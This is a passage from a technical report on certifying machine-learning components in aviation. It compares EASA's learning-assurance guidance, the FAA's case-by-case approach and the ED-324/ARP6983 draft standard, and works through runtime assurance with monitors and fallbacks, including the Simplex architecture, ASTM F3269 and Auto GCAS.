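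For the second group, developers have to identify what needs explaining and choose methods that meet the need. One aim is to show that the network has no unintended behaviour, so explainability partly substitutes for traceability to requirements. EASA's illustrative examples include pictures of what individual filters respond to, and saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most influenced an output. The atoms that Valentin and colleagues found in a runway-detection network would also fit. However, EXP-03 only requires developers to identify and document methods that satisfy the needs they have specified, and EASA sets no standard for how much an explanation must reveal.

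Other explainability objectives apply while the system is running. The system should indicate how confident it is in each output and detect when its inputs leave the ODD or its performance falls below the expected level. It should also record enough data for investigators to reconstruct what it did. Checking whether inputs are within the ODD is simple for the weight estimator's 14 flight parameters but much harder for camera images.

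Developers may still fall short on learning assurance or explainability. Under SRM-01, they must decide whether the remaining risk calls for an extra layer of protection and, if so, provide it under SRM-02. They might monitor the network's output and switch to a conventional backup, or let the pilot turn the function off. EASA accepts such measures only to compensate for gaps in learning assurance and explainability, not for an incomplete safety assessment or weak information security.

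### AI levels and limits on criticality

EASA also classifies systems by how much authority people hand over to them. The examples in the table are invented.

| AI level | Division of work | Example on a taxiway |
|---|---|---|
| 1A | The system adds to what the person perceives | Highlights signs on a display |
| 1B | The system helps the person choose an action | Suggests which way to turn |
| 2A | The system acts towards the person's goal under a fixed division of tasks | Brakes at a stop sign, and the pilot can override it |
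| 2B | Person and system share a goal and can reassign tasks as they go | Shares the taxiing with the pilot |
| 3A | The system decides and acts, and a person safeguards it | Taxis alone while a remote supervisor watches |
| 3B | The system decides and acts unsupervised | Taxis with no supervisor |

The AI level mainly determines which human-factors objectives apply. It is largely independent of the design assurance level, and EASA points out that even a 1A system could be safety-critical. A wrong display can lead to a fatal decision even when the pilot makes every decision.

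For supervised learning, in which every training example has a label, EASA will not at first accept learned components with items at level A or B, the two most critical levels. For unsupervised learning, which uses unlabelled examples, it will accept only level D, partly because bounds on the generalisation gap are even harder to obtain. EASA says it excludes levels A and B because there is little operational experience with its guidance and because nobody has yet worked out an acceptable method for some of the hardest objectives.

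These limits would exclude the version of the sign classifier that steers the aircraft, but not the level D version that reads signs aloud or the level C version that brakes with a pilot in charge. They could still undermine the argument for the level C version, which combined two networks that each met only the level D objectives. EASA does not allow any reduction in assurance level for items inside an "AI/ML constituent", its term for a network grouped with the code that prepares its inputs and processes its outputs. The developers might try to place each network in its own constituent, since different constituents in one system may have different levels. EASA would then require them to check that the errors of the supposedly independent items are uncorrelated, which the published studies of the classifier did not measure.

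### From guidance to regulation

EASA is now turning the Concept Paper into rules. Article 108 of the European Union's AI Act amended the EU's basic aviation regulation, and EASA has to carry the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into aviation. According to *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, the terms of reference for rulemaking task RMT.0742, EASA will do this in four parts. It will first write a general framework, then general methods of compliance and guidance. It will then adapt the rules for the domains named in Article 108, and finally those for other domains, such as aerodromes.

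EASA published its first proposal, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. It covers AI assurance, human factors and ethics, and contains what EASA describes as detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness. According to an announcement reposted in Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open*, the proposal applies to AI levels 1 and 2 and to supervised and unsupervised learning. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) quotes the agency as wanting to allow "controlled experimentation with AI in lower-risk areas", which is consistent with the Concept Paper's limits on criticality.

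The comment period closed in March 2026. In September, Ryan (2026) reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that EASA had not yet published its responses. EASA had also not yet issued a second proposal, planned for 2026, which will apply the general framework to individual parts of aviation, including aircraft design. For detailed technical methods, EASA is looking partly to industry standards such as the draft ED-324.

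On 3 June 2026, EASA (2026) released a proposed Issue 03 of the Concept Paper and invited comments until 12 August. It adds AI level 3 and two further techniques: reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards, and symbolic AI, which draws conclusions from explicitly stated knowledge.

mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an essay on the opening chapters, describes two changes that bear on certification. The first is that EASA now calls the definition of operating conditions a "proxy" for traceability. Instead of tracing an output to a requirement, developers show that it occurred within the declared conditions. This is a candid description, but it concedes a good deal, since a network can make a serious error on an input well inside its ODD.

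The second change is credit for a "net safety benefit". If a system demonstrably makes operations safer, EASA could lower its required assurance level by one step, though never for the most catastrophic failures. This might move a function from level B to level C, the highest level that Issue 02 accepts. The applicant would have less to show about the network's internals but would need convincing evidence of the benefit, which may be hard to collect before the system enters service.

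### Whether a good process shows a good model

The main objection to learning assurance is that a team can follow every step and still produce a bad network. Conventional development has the same weakness, since careful programmers also make mistakes, but its reviewers can read the finished design and compare it with the requirements. Reviewers of a neural network can examine the data, the plans and the training records, all of which precede the trained network they want to assess.

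In the motorway experiment by Cheng and colleagues, networks trained on identical data differed widely in the maximum speed they could suggest for moving towards a vehicle on the left. An assessor who checked only the data would therefore have given them all the same result.

EASA replies that learning assurance does not rest on process alone, because its definition includes performance, generalisation and robustness. Developers have to measure all three on the trained model and again on the converted one. LM-11 also requires them to analyse how much the result changes when they alter the training data, the random starting weights or the settings. A team that did this for the motorway networks might have noticed the difference, but only if it had measured leftward speed with a vehicle alongside. Cheng and colleagues calculated the maximum speeds over a whole region of inputs. EASA considers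 such formal methods promising for robustness but currently limited to small regions around individual inputs.

The reply therefore refutes the claim that EASA checks only paperwork. It is weaker against the claim that the checks cannot establish very low failure rates, because the direct evidence comes mostly from sampling. EASA in effect accepts this limitation by excluding levels A and B. According to mefby, Issue 03 goes further and states that nobody can exhaustively verify a learning system, so the aim is to bound and manage the uncertainty.

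Werner (2026), in *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation*, finds that EASA sets high-level objectives but gives only limited guidance on turning assumptions about a system's operation into evidence about the network. One applicant could define the ODD of a sign reader with four kinds of weather, and another could define the ODD of the same sign reader with forty. Both could report that they had covered every pair of parameters.

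Some errors in these definitions will emerge only in service. EASA wants developers to set thresholds in advance and keep comparing operational data with their original assumptions. If an airline began flying to snowier airports, the data would show the change, and the developer could restrict or retrain the system. This works best when individual errors have minor consequences, because the data arrive only after aircraft have flown in the new conditions.

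## The FAA's case-by-case approach and the joint industry standard

EASA wrote general objectives for machine learning before it approved any networks for use on aircraft. The FAA began with individual projects and plans to write general guidance from what it learns. In its 2024 roadmap, the FAA says that AI applications vary so much that a single guideline on the necessary evidence might not be feasible or appropriate. A joint committee that includes both authorities is drafting ED-324/ARP6983, a standard that the authorities could accept for machine learning as they accept DO-178C for conventional software.

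### The FAA's roadmap

The FAA released the roadmap on 24 July 2024. The first of its seven principles is to work within existing rules where possible. Those rules require a system to perform its intended function without creating an unacceptable hazard, however it was built. The FAA therefore expects them to be adequate for frozen networks, but it lacks guidance on how to show compliance when nobody can trace a network's weights to requirements.

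The FAA would handle most other questions as it does now. For example, if pilots misunderstood a mode of an AI-based autopilot, it would treat that as an ordinary automation problem unless AI added a risk that other automation would not have. The FAA also wants people to treat AI as an algorithm and not as a person, partly to keep responsibility clear. When a network takes over a pilot's task, responsibility for that task moves to the system's designer. A pilot who thinks of the network as a colleague may also expect it to fail the way a person would.

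The roadmap favours starting where errors do the least harm. A company could try a network on an experimental aircraft or a small drone, or use it on an airliner for a function whose failure has only minor effects. The roadmap also puts frozen networks before adaptive ones. In 2024 the FAA thought internationally agreed methods for highly critical frozen networks might be possible in three to five years, but expected adaptive systems to remain a research topic for more than three years.

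Failure analysis is particularly difficult for neural networks. Engineers normally list the ways a part can fail and trace the effects, but the FAA acknowledges that they may not be able to identify a network's abnormal behaviour in advance. It suggests extensive stress tests of the network, followed by more tests of the system and the whole aircraft.

### Issue papers and later policy

The FAA and an applicant use an issue paper to work out how to handle a new or unusual certification question on a particular project. It serves much the same purpose as EASA's Certification Review Item. For a neural network, it might identify the DO-178C objectives that do not fit, the applicant's proposed alternatives, and what the FAA will accept.

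The case-by-case approach is flexible, but the next applicant may have to negotiate many of the same points again. The FAA therefore planned to turn its experience into guidance in stages. By the end of 2024, it would draft a policy statement asking applicants to disclose any use of AI early, and a memo listing points to discuss. In early 2026, it would publish position papers on particular uses of AI, each based on several issue papers. It had not set a date for advisory circulars, which would give general guidance.

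Little of this seems to have reached the public. The FAA's *Aircraft Certification Service (AIR) Draft Policy Open for Comment* page listed no drafts on 28 September 2026, although it would not show final policies or internal drafts. The FAA did issue an AI policy in 2025, *Generative AI Tools and Services*, but it does not cover aircraft approval. *FAA Sets Interim AI Policy for Agency Personnel* (Gilbert, 2025) reports that the policy covers the use of generative AI by the agency's staff and contractors. Under the policy, staff and contractors may not cite such tools as direct evidence for a decision.

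According to Paul and colleagues, the FAA and NASA are also considering the Overarching Properties as the basis for an alternative means of compliance. A bill introduced in Congress in February would require the FAA to adopt criteria for writing issue papers and for turning recurring ones into stable policy, according to Congress.wiki's *Aviation Innovation and Global Competitiveness Act* (2026).

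### The Recommended Cruise Level network

The avionics company Collins Aerospace has taken a neural network through the issue paper process. Its Recommended Cruise Level function suggests the best cruising altitude to the pilot, which depends on conditions such as the aircraft's weight and the wind. Collins replaced the usual algorithm, which needs a lot of computation, with a compact neural network. In *Certifying the Future* (Evans, 2025), an account of a conference panel, Kyle Ford of Collins explains that the goal was to test the certification path itself and that the network was not a new capability.

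The function is level D because it only makes a recommendation and the pilot decides. A poor recommendation would probably waste some fuel. Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works for Collins, report that a low-criticality function was chosen deliberately so that the company and the FAA could concentrate on the new kinds of evidence without exposing flights to much risk.

Collins began by submitting a white paper that covered:

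- the network's design, intended use and ODD
- the training data, how Collins collected and prepared them, and the training procedure, with its tools and settings
- test results showing that the trained network met its requirements for accuracy and reliability

After working together for more than a year, Collins and the FAA agreed on a method of compliance and recorded it in an approved issue paper, SP06883WI-Q. It applies to several technical standard orders, which are the FAA's minimum performance standards for particular types of equipment. The network was only one part of a larger program, but the FAA did not treat that as a reason to relax the assurance requirements.

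Dmitriev and colleagues had argued that a frozen network could meet the level D objectives. The Collins case shows that the FAA will accept a method for doing so, at least for one function. It does not address level C, and it does not show how well the network performs, because Bezzecchi and colleagues do not report error rates, the number of tests or the size of the network.

The task was also unusually easy to test, because the conventional algorithm can supply a reference answer for any input. No existing algorithm can do the same for, say, every image of a runway sign. If the conventional algorithm takes one second per case, a single computer could produce 86,400 test cases a day. If the network passed them all, its failure rate would be below about one in 29,000 with 95% confidence, provided the cases were independent and resembled those in service.

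In its roadmap, the FAA proposes studying three uses of AI: solving equations faster, recognising features in images, and perceiving the aircraft's surroundings. The Collins network is an example of the first, and its approval is weak evidence about the other two.

### Six properties of a trained model

In meetings with industry, the FAA has described six properties that it wants applicants to address for each learned component. Applicants would write requirements based on these properties and show that the deployed system meets them. The definitions in the table follow Bezzecchi and colleagues, and the requirements are invented examples for a cruise-altitude network.

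| Property | Meaning | Illustrative requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | How closely outputs match the expected outputs in the data used to build the model | The average error on these data is at most 100 feet |
| Behaviour | What the model outputs inside and outside its ODD | Inside the ODD, it never recommends an altitude above the aircraft's limit; outside, the system shows no recommendation |
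| Expected error | The statistical error when the model makes predictions | The average error on new flights is at most 200 feet |
| Level of confidence | A statistical assessment of how good the output is | With 95% confidence, at least 99% of recommendations are within 500 feet of the reference |
| Sensitivity | How much the output changes when an input changes slightly | A 1% change in weight moves the recommendation by at most 300 feet |
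| Data completeness | Whether the data cover all valid inputs | Every relevant combination of weight, wind and temperature ranges has at least 50 examples |

Precision and expected error may use the same formula on different data. If the average error is 100 feet on the training data but 400 feet on new flights, the network generalises poorly. As defined, confidence could be either a claim about the whole model or a score attached to each output. The example uses the first meaning, and testers could support such a claim with about 300 independent flights if every recommendation was close enough.

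The sensitivity requirement shows how easily a reasonable-looking number can be wrong. Suppose an aircraft would burn almost the same amount of fuel at 34,000 and 38,000 feet. A slight change in the wind could move the best altitude by 4,000 feet, and a network that followed it correctly would fail a similar limit on sensitivity to wind. A better requirement might be that flying at the recommended altitude never uses over 1% more fuel than flying at the best one. Engineers would have to understand the task well enough to notice this, however they built the function.

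Data completeness can also conflict with expected error. The MLEAP project found a similar conflict between completeness and representativeness. Pham (2025), the FAA's chief scientific adviser on machine learning, warns in *Taxonomy of Machine Learning, and its Role in Developing AI Systems* that oversampling part of the ODD can shift a model. Developers could avoid the conflict by using an evenly spread dataset to look for gaps and a realistic one to estimate the expected error.

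### The statement of concerns

SAE International and EUROCAE set up their joint committee on AI in 2019. Its first major publication, the statement of concerns *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (SAE International, 2021), assesses whether existing aviation standards for software, hardware and systems suit machine learning, and outlines what a new standard would need.

Most of the committee's concerns are the problems already met with DO-178C: missing traceability, gaps in the training data, unintended behaviour and designs that people cannot read. The committee also worried about how networks would work with conventional systems. For example, a braking system might be designed to take a yes or no from a sign reader. If 2% of those answers are wrong, the braking system's designers have to allow for the errors even when the sign reader is working as specified. According to Bezzecchi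 and colleagues, both the FAA and EASA have endorsed the committee's concerns.

### The machine learning constituent

The committee's draft standard, ED-324/ARP6983, follows a W-shaped process like EASA's and adds a unit of assurance between the system and its individual hardware and software items. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a set of slides for an FAA meeting, calls this unit a machine learning constituent. Like EASA's constituent, it groups one or more models with the data processing needed to run them, and developers treat it as a single entity for assurance.

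A category 1 constituent contains whole items. For example, a sign reader might have one software item that crops and rescales camera images and a separate chip that runs the network. A category 2 constituent is part of one item, such as a small cruise-altitude network inside a larger flight-planning program.

The draft groups these parts because errors can arise between them. Suppose engineers train the sign reader on images with brightness values from 0 to 1, but the onboard software supplies values from 0 to 255. The image software and the chip could each meet their own specifications, yet the combination would misread signs. Under the draft, DO-178C still applies to the software items, and its hardware counterpart, DO-254, applies to the hardware. But developers also have to compare the implemented model with the trained one after integration, because checking each item separately cannot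 show that the two match.

The first issue of the standard covers only models that are trained offline on labelled examples and then frozen, and only up to level C. Developers still carry out the usual hazard assessment, and cannot use the standard if the assessment calls for level A or B, for which the committee has not agreed on guidance. The standard will also apply to ground systems for air traffic management, but it does not cover human factors or information security.

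Agreement has taken longer than the committee planned. SAE's first ballot closed in April 2025 and produced about 1,800 comments, a total that does not separate serious objections from requests for better wording. EUROCAE opened a consultation in August 2025, and the committee then planned a second SAE ballot for March 2026 and publication in June.

In October 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed ED-324 as a draft, with publication targeted for 31 December. The reports with supporting information and use cases are due on 30 June 2027. If these dates hold, the first developers to use ED-324 will wait six months for its official worked examples. A later issue of the standard is to cover more techniques, such as reinforcement learning.

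### Judging the process or the product

The FAA's main objection is that the draft focuses too much on how developers build a network and too little on evaluating the network they deploy. Pham argues that engineers decide what an item must do independently of how its developer will build it, so they should also verify it independently of how it was built. On this view, the same tests should apply to a cruise-altitude function whether it uses a conventional algorithm or a neural network.

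DO-178C works differently, because it mostly concerns how developers wrote and checked the software. But the FAA's *Technical Discipline* page on machine learning says that assurance of these systems "cannot rely on traditional aviation design assurance". The usual process reveals less about a network than about conventional software, so it is reasonable to ask for more direct evidence about the network.

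Such evidence can expose errors that do not appear in records of the process. Cofer (2023) describes applying a formal verification tool to a Boeing collision-avoidance network. The tool showed that, as expected, the aircraft always turned away from an intruder flying in the same direction less than 2,750 metres away. But it also showed that the aircraft did not turn away from an oncoming intruder at the minimum distance. A reviewer could hardly have discovered this from the training plan or the settings.

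However, measurements of the finished network are reliable only if the process behind them is trustworthy. An assessor usually can't tell from the final weights whether test flights were also in the training data, or whether the developers reported only the best of many networks, so the assessor needs records of how they handled the data. At higher assurance levels, the FAA would also need more than measured accuracy because of the limits of sampling.

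The committee disputes that its draft ignores the product. SAE International and EUROCAE describe the draft as performance-based, with system-level requirements that guide both performance and data quality. They also state in their slides that a deployed model is either correct and qualified, or incorrect and not qualified. For a network, "correct" can only mean that it meets its requirements, including the permitted error rate. The dispute is therefore mostly about how much weight to give each kind of evidence.

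EASA is more concerned about timing and scope. It wants the standard in time to support its AI rulemaking, which Ryan reported is already moving on to individual areas of aviation. If the standard is delayed again, Europe could have rules before the industry has agreed on a method for meeting them. AIA, a trade association for American aerospace companies, warns instead that regulators who move too quickly could create a fragmented system that nobody can harmonise later.

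EASA has also set conditions on the content. The standard must continue to cover both aircraft and air traffic management, address machine learning from end to end, and reflect a wide range of industry practice, drawn from several use cases and from certification projects already under way. The delay to the use-case report makes it harder to judge whether the standard meets the last condition.

### Evidence that could satisfy both authorities

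Bezzecchi and colleagues advise developers to prepare for the stricter requirement on each point until the authorities agree. Much of the evidence could serve both authorities. The table lists a possible shared set of evidence for a cruise-altitude network, roughly matched to the FAA's properties and EASA's objectives.

| Evidence | FAA property | EASA objective |
|---|---|---|
| Data sources, label checks and counts of examples across the ODD | Data completeness | DM-07, DM-08 |
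| Errors on the training data and on an independent test set, with confidence limits | Precision, expected error, confidence | LM-04, LM-09, LM-14 |
| Largest output change for small input changes, proved where possible | Sensitivity | Robustness under learning assurance |
| Tests of outputs inside the ODD and of the system's response outside it | Behaviour | LM-10 and monitoring of the ODD |
| Comparison of the trained model with the version on the aircraft computer | Supports all six for the deployed system | IMP-06 |
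| Records of training runs and every use of the test set | None directly, but the measurements depend on it | LM-05 and data traceability |

To answer the FAA's objection, the developer should repeat the main measurements on the final aircraft computer and present them as the central evidence. The developer would then use the records to show why an assessor can trust the measurements. EASA could examine the same records in more detail for learning assurance.

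Different numerical thresholds would be a fairly small obstacle. If one authority wanted 95% confidence that a network succeeds at least 99% of the time, and the other wanted 99% confidence, the number of failure-free tests required would rise from about 300 to 460. Different definitions of the operational design domain (ODD) could require far more work, because the developer might have to collect new data and retrain the network. The authorities would save applicants the most work by agreeing on the ODD before training starts.

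Bezzecchi and colleagues recommend joint certification projects and greater use of the existing US–EU safety agreement, so that each authority can accept the other's findings. A joint review of the Collins network would be a manageable first step, because the network is frozen and level D. A level C project would resolve more questions, because the applicant would have to convince both authorities that other evidence can make up for missing traceability and uninformative structural coverage.

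## Runtime assurance with a monitor and a fallback

Neither EASA's guidance nor the draft industry standard yet provides a way to approve a learned component at level A or B. Designers can instead use runtime assurance to try to keep a network's errors from causing harm. A verified monitor watches the network and switches to a verified fallback before harm occurs.

*Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) relates runtime assurance to DO-178C's concern with unintended behaviour. The network may still behave in unintended ways, but the surrounding architecture has to stop that behaviour from affecting the aircraft's safety.

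### The Simplex architecture

The best-known design of this kind is the Simplex architecture. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, in *ASTM F3269*, trace the term to a 1998 paper by Seto and colleagues and describe how Lui Sha applied it in aerospace in 2001. It has three parts:

- The complex controller performs well, but nobody has fully verified it. Here it is the network.
- The simple controller does less, but engineers can verify it completely. It serves as the fallback.
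- The decision logic, which engineers also verify, monitors the situation and determines which controller is in charge.

The main point of Sha's paper, as Foo summarises it in the slides *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, is that reliability depends less on how much two versions of a program differ than on having a simple, reliable core that protects the critical functions. The developers of the runway sign classifier relied instead on the difference between two networks, neither of which anyone could fully verify.

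The simple controller does not have to do the same job as the complex one. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) calls this asymmetry fundamental to Simplex. A network might steer an aircraft along a taxiway, choose its speed and keep it on schedule, while the fallback only brakes.

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) states that verifying safety does not become harder as the complex controller grows, and that engineers need not repeat the verification when they change that controller. A developer could therefore retrain the network without verifying the monitor again. But if the new network made dangerous errors more often, the aircraft would depend more on the monitor.

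### Deciding when to switch

Suppose a network controls the speed of a taxiing aircraft that must not cross a stop line. The aircraft is moving at v = 10 m/s. It can accelerate at up to a = 1 m/s² and brake at b = 2 m/s². The monitor runs a check every T = 0.5 seconds, and the fallback brakes the aircraft to a halt.

Stopping from 10 m/s takes v²/2b = 25 metres. If the aircraft is 20 metres from the line, it has not yet crossed it, but it can no longer avoid doing so. The recoverable set contains all the states from which the fallback can still keep the system safe. In this example, it contains every combination of speed v and distance d for which

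d ≥ v²/2b

The monitor cannot wait until the aircraft is 25 metres away, because the network will stay in control until the next check. The rule is to leave the network in control only while the fallback could still keep the system safe after one more decision period, whatever the network does in that time. The worst it can do is accelerate as hard as possible:

1. In half a second, the aircraft travels 10 × 0.5 + ½ × 1 × 0.5² = 5.125 metres.
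2. Its speed rises to 10.5 m/s.
3. It then needs 10.5²/(2 × 2) = 27.56 metres to stop.

The total is about 32.7 metres. If the line is closer than that at any check, the monitor has to switch to the fallback.

To see why this rule is sufficient, suppose the aircraft is in the recoverable set at one check. If the monitor leaves the network in control, the aircraft will still be in the set at the next check. If the monitor switches, the fallback can stop in time. The same reasoning applies at every later check. The only assumption about the network is that it cannot exceed the aircraft's physical limits.

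It does assume a good deal about the aircraft, as the table shows. Each row changes one condition of the example.

| Condition | Distance at which the monitor must switch |
|---|---|
| Original example | 32.7 m |
| The monitor can see that the network will hold its speed until the next check | 30.0 m |
| The measured position may be wrong by up to 3 m | 35.7 m |
| The aircraft keeps accelerating for 0.3 s before the brakes respond | 37.5 m |
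| A slippery surface halves the braking | 60.3 m |
| The aircraft is moving at 5 m/s | 10.2 m |

The position error is easy to handle because it is at most 3 metres, so the monitor treats the line as 3 metres closer than it appears. If the error had no limit, no switching distance would be safe, since an aircraft that appears to be 500 metres away might already be at the line.

Engineers can then claim only a probability. If position errors followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of one metre, a 3-metre margin would be too small for about one reading in 740, and a 5-metre margin for about one in 3.5 million. But some satellite navigation errors don't fit the curve, such as those caused by a signal reflecting off a hangar. Engineers would learn little about these rare errors from a few thousand ordinary readings. By the 3/n rule for failure-free tests, they would need three million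 independent readings, all within the margin, to show that fewer than one in a million exceeds it.

Few problems have a recoverable set as simple as this one. Hobbs and colleagues describe an alternative in which the monitor simulates the fallback from the current state at every check. If the simulated path comes too close to danger, the monitor switches to the fallback. This method handles changing surroundings better, but longer predictions are more sensitive to noise. The simulation also checks only a finite number of points along the path, so it could miss a brief violation between them.

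*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) describes a variant that allows an unverified fallback by replacing the advance proof of the fallback with checks during operation. In the taxiing example, the fallback could propose a complete braking plan every half second. A verified program would check each plan, and the aircraft would always keep the latest one that passed. Mehmood and colleagues prove that their architecture is safe. In one case study, it prevents collisions within groups of simulated F-16s even though the neural networks controlling them sometimes give unsafe commands.

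### ASTM F3269 and the division of assurance levels

The standards organisation ASTM has a standard for such architectures, F3269. The current edition, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), is mainly for drones but may also suit parts of crewed aircraft. It applies to any "complex function", including a trained network, that has not gone through accepted aviation assurance.

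| Part in F3269 | Role in the taxiing example | Assurance needed |
|---|---|---|
| Complex function | The network chooses the speed | Not fixed by the standard |
| Input manager | Rejects impossible data, such as a position that jumps 200 metres between checks | Level of the whole function |
| Safety monitor | Compares the distance to the line with the switching distance | Level of the whole function |
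| Switch | Passes on exactly one command at a time | Level of the whole function |
| Recovery function | Brakes | Level of the whole function |

Nagarajan and colleagues explain that the hazard determines the levels. If the network's function requires level A, every part that protects against the network's errors also requires level A. Meeting level A is demanding but feasible for the taxiing monitor, which evaluates one short formula. Its developers can write low-level requirements for that formula, trace every line of code to them and achieve meaningful MC/DC coverage.

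Developers can provide less evidence for the network itself, though ASTM warns against using runtime assurance to make up for poor design. They can also take partial credit for assurance work already done on the network.

F3269 separates the limit that the system must never cross from the threshold at which the monitor acts. In the example, the limit is the stop line and the threshold is 32.7 metres. The designer has to account for every delay between the sensor reading and the completed recovery. If the aircraft crosses the limit, the runtime assurance has failed.

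Designers also have to determine the system's coverage, meaning the situations in which at least one monitor can detect misbehaviour and at least one fallback can keep the aircraft safe. This is unrelated to structural coverage of code. For example, the monitor might work wherever satellite navigation is available, while engineers have verified the fallback, braking, only on dry and wet pavement. The system then has no coverage on ice, even where the monitor works. Under F3269, the designer has to add a fallback for ice or prevent the network from controlling the aircraft there.

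An applicant who follows F3269 still has to convince the authority that the architecture suits the particular aircraft. ASTM observed in 2021 that no formal guidance had been accepted for certifying commercial drones with such functions.

### The reliability argument

The numerical case for runtime assurance rests on a product. An unsafe demand is an occasion on which the network would cause an accident if nothing intervened. Then

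loss rate = rate of unsafe demands × P(monitor or fallback fails, given such a demand)

Suppose the network makes an unsafe demand once in 1,000 flight hours. If the monitor misses one demand in 10,000 and the fallback fails in one in 10,000, the chance that either fails is at most 2 in 10,000 per demand. The loss rate is then at most 2 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. To meet the target of 10⁻⁹ per hour for catastrophic failures, the chance that either fails would have to be no more than one in a million per demand.

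Testing can feasibly establish the rate of unsafe demands, because this takes about 3,000 hours without one, compared with the three billion failure-free hours needed to support a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour. Runtime assurance therefore moves most of the burden of proof from the network to the monitor and the fallback, which are much simpler programs.

For the second factor, engineers can use Rushby's idea that a program may be perfect. If the evidence supports a 99.99% chance that the monitor and fallback contain no dangerous fault, engineers can multiply the remaining 0.01% by the rate of unsafe demands. They do not have to assume that the monitor's faults are unrelated to the network's, because a perfect program has no faults. Perfection is more plausible for a formula about braking than for thousands of trained weights. However, even a perfect program gives a wrong answer when its sensor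 reports the wrong position.

Multiplying the network's failure rate by the monitor's miss rate can badly understate the risk, mainly because the two may share sensors. Suppose the network makes an unsafe demand once in 1,000 hours, and in tests the monitor misses one dangerous situation in 1,000. Multiplying these gives 10⁻⁶ per hour. Now suppose both use the same satellite receiver, and once in 10,000 hours it places the aircraft 40 metres farther from the line than it is. Because the line appears distant, the network keeps going and the monitor does not intervene. This fault alone causes 10⁻⁴ losses per hour, a hundred times the calculated figure.

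The formula is still correct, but the second factor has to be the chance that the monitor fails given an unsafe demand. When the receiver causes the demand, that chance is 100%. Even separate sensors do not guarantee independence. Suppose a monitor misses 0.1% of dangerous situations in clear weather and 10% in fog, which is present 1% of the time. Its average miss rate is about 0.2%, but if 90% of the network's errors occur in fog, the monitor will miss about 9% of those errors.

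Nuclear engineers face a similar problem. *GURU* (2026) cites operating experience with digital control systems where the main concern was software faults shared by every identical copy. The established defence is to use different designs, but for a perception system the designs also need to differ in what they can sense and in the conditions that make them fail.

### Ground-collision avoidance in fighters

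The clearest success for runtime assurance, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), backs up a human pilot rather than a neural network. It entered service on American F-16 fighters in 2014. ASTM uses ground-collision avoidance as an example and treats the pilot as the unassured function, because even a licensed pilot can become disoriented or lose consciousness.

The system repeatedly predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it began a recovery, and compares that path with a stored map of the terrain. When the predicted path comes too close to the ground, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up at five times the force of gravity. It returns control once the aircraft is clear. The fallback is a single manoeuvre that engineers could verify in advance and pilots already understood.

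In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. Hobbs and colleagues recount that the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The instructor told the student three times to recover. At about the third call, Auto GCAS took over and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

This is direct evidence that the architecture can work in service with a complex controller that nobody could verify. It does not show that the architecture is reliable enough for airliners. Hobbs and colleagues give the system's reliability as 98%. If this means that it succeeds in 98 of 100 demands, it would fail to prevent one in 50 of the collisions that would otherwise occur. That is still a large benefit for a fighter pilot. But if a network in an airliner made one unsafe demand in 1,000 hours, its monitor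 and fallback would have to fail 20,000 times less often than this to reach 10⁻⁹ per hour.

Auto GCAS must not act during landing or aerial refuelling, when the aircraft is flying too slowly, or when a supporting subsystem has failed. The pilot can also turn it off. These restrictions are sensible, but they mean the system does not protect against accidents in those situations.

### A learned taxiing system with several monitors

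Collins Aerospace and Boeing applied the same idea to a network that estimates an aircraft's position relative to the centreline from camera images. Cofer's account of the demonstration describes three conventional ways of checking how far the aircraft has drifted sideways:

- A satellite monitor adds up the measured velocity over time.
- A vision monitor finds the painted centreline by looking for edges and patterns.
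- An inertial monitor adds up measured accelerations when the other two are unavailable.

The system's selector continually chooses the monitor with the best confidence estimate. A separate program then commands the aircraft to continue normally, slow down or halt. The engineers generated the selector and this program from formal specifications, along with proofs that both are correct.

Slowing down is a useful intermediate response. In the earlier taxiing example, halving the speed reduces the switching distance from 32.7 to 10.2 metres. It also gives the network time to improve its estimate, and the aircraft may not have to stop on the runway.

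To simulate a dangerous defect, the engineers trained one network only on morning images and ran it at four in the afternoon. They trained another only on afternoon images and ran it at noon. The monitors intervened both times and kept the aircraft safe. This shows that the architecture can keep an aircraft safe despite a badly trained network, even if no one has diagnosed the defect. But two deliberately chosen defects are far too few to estimate how often the monitors would miss an error.

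The monitors are also not fully independent. The vision monitor periodically resets the position used by the satellite monitor, and the inertial monitor starts from the better of their two estimates. If the vision monitor misidentified a repaired crack as the centreline, the error could spread to the other two. Glare could also cause errors in both the vision monitor and the network if they used the same camera.

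The inertial monitor has a different weakness, because small acceleration errors quickly add up to large position errors. A constant acceleration error of 0.01 m/s² produces a position error of 0.005t² metres after t seconds, which exceeds 3 metres after about 25 seconds. The monitor's margin therefore has to grow with time, until the aircraft has to stop or get a better position estimate.

Warwick's *Boeing Assesses AI Certifiability In Automated Taxiing, Runway Safety* reports that Boeing has also demonstrated an experimental automated taxi system on a Cessna Caravan, in a project with EASA on requirements for safety-related AI. Demonstrations like these have not yet produced a settled method for approval. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (June 2026), an FAA-funded report, describes a project that assessed runtime assurance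 and other techniques from 2021 to 2024. It concludes that aviation still needs significant advances in assurance frameworks and certification processes, and recommends new AI-specific standards and more research on real-time monitoring.

### Why perception is the hard case

Checking an answer is sometimes much easier than finding it. For example, a short program can confirm that a list is in alphabetical order, however complicated the program that sorted it. Similarly, the taxiing and ground-collision monitors need only position, speed and a map to determine whether a command is dangerous.

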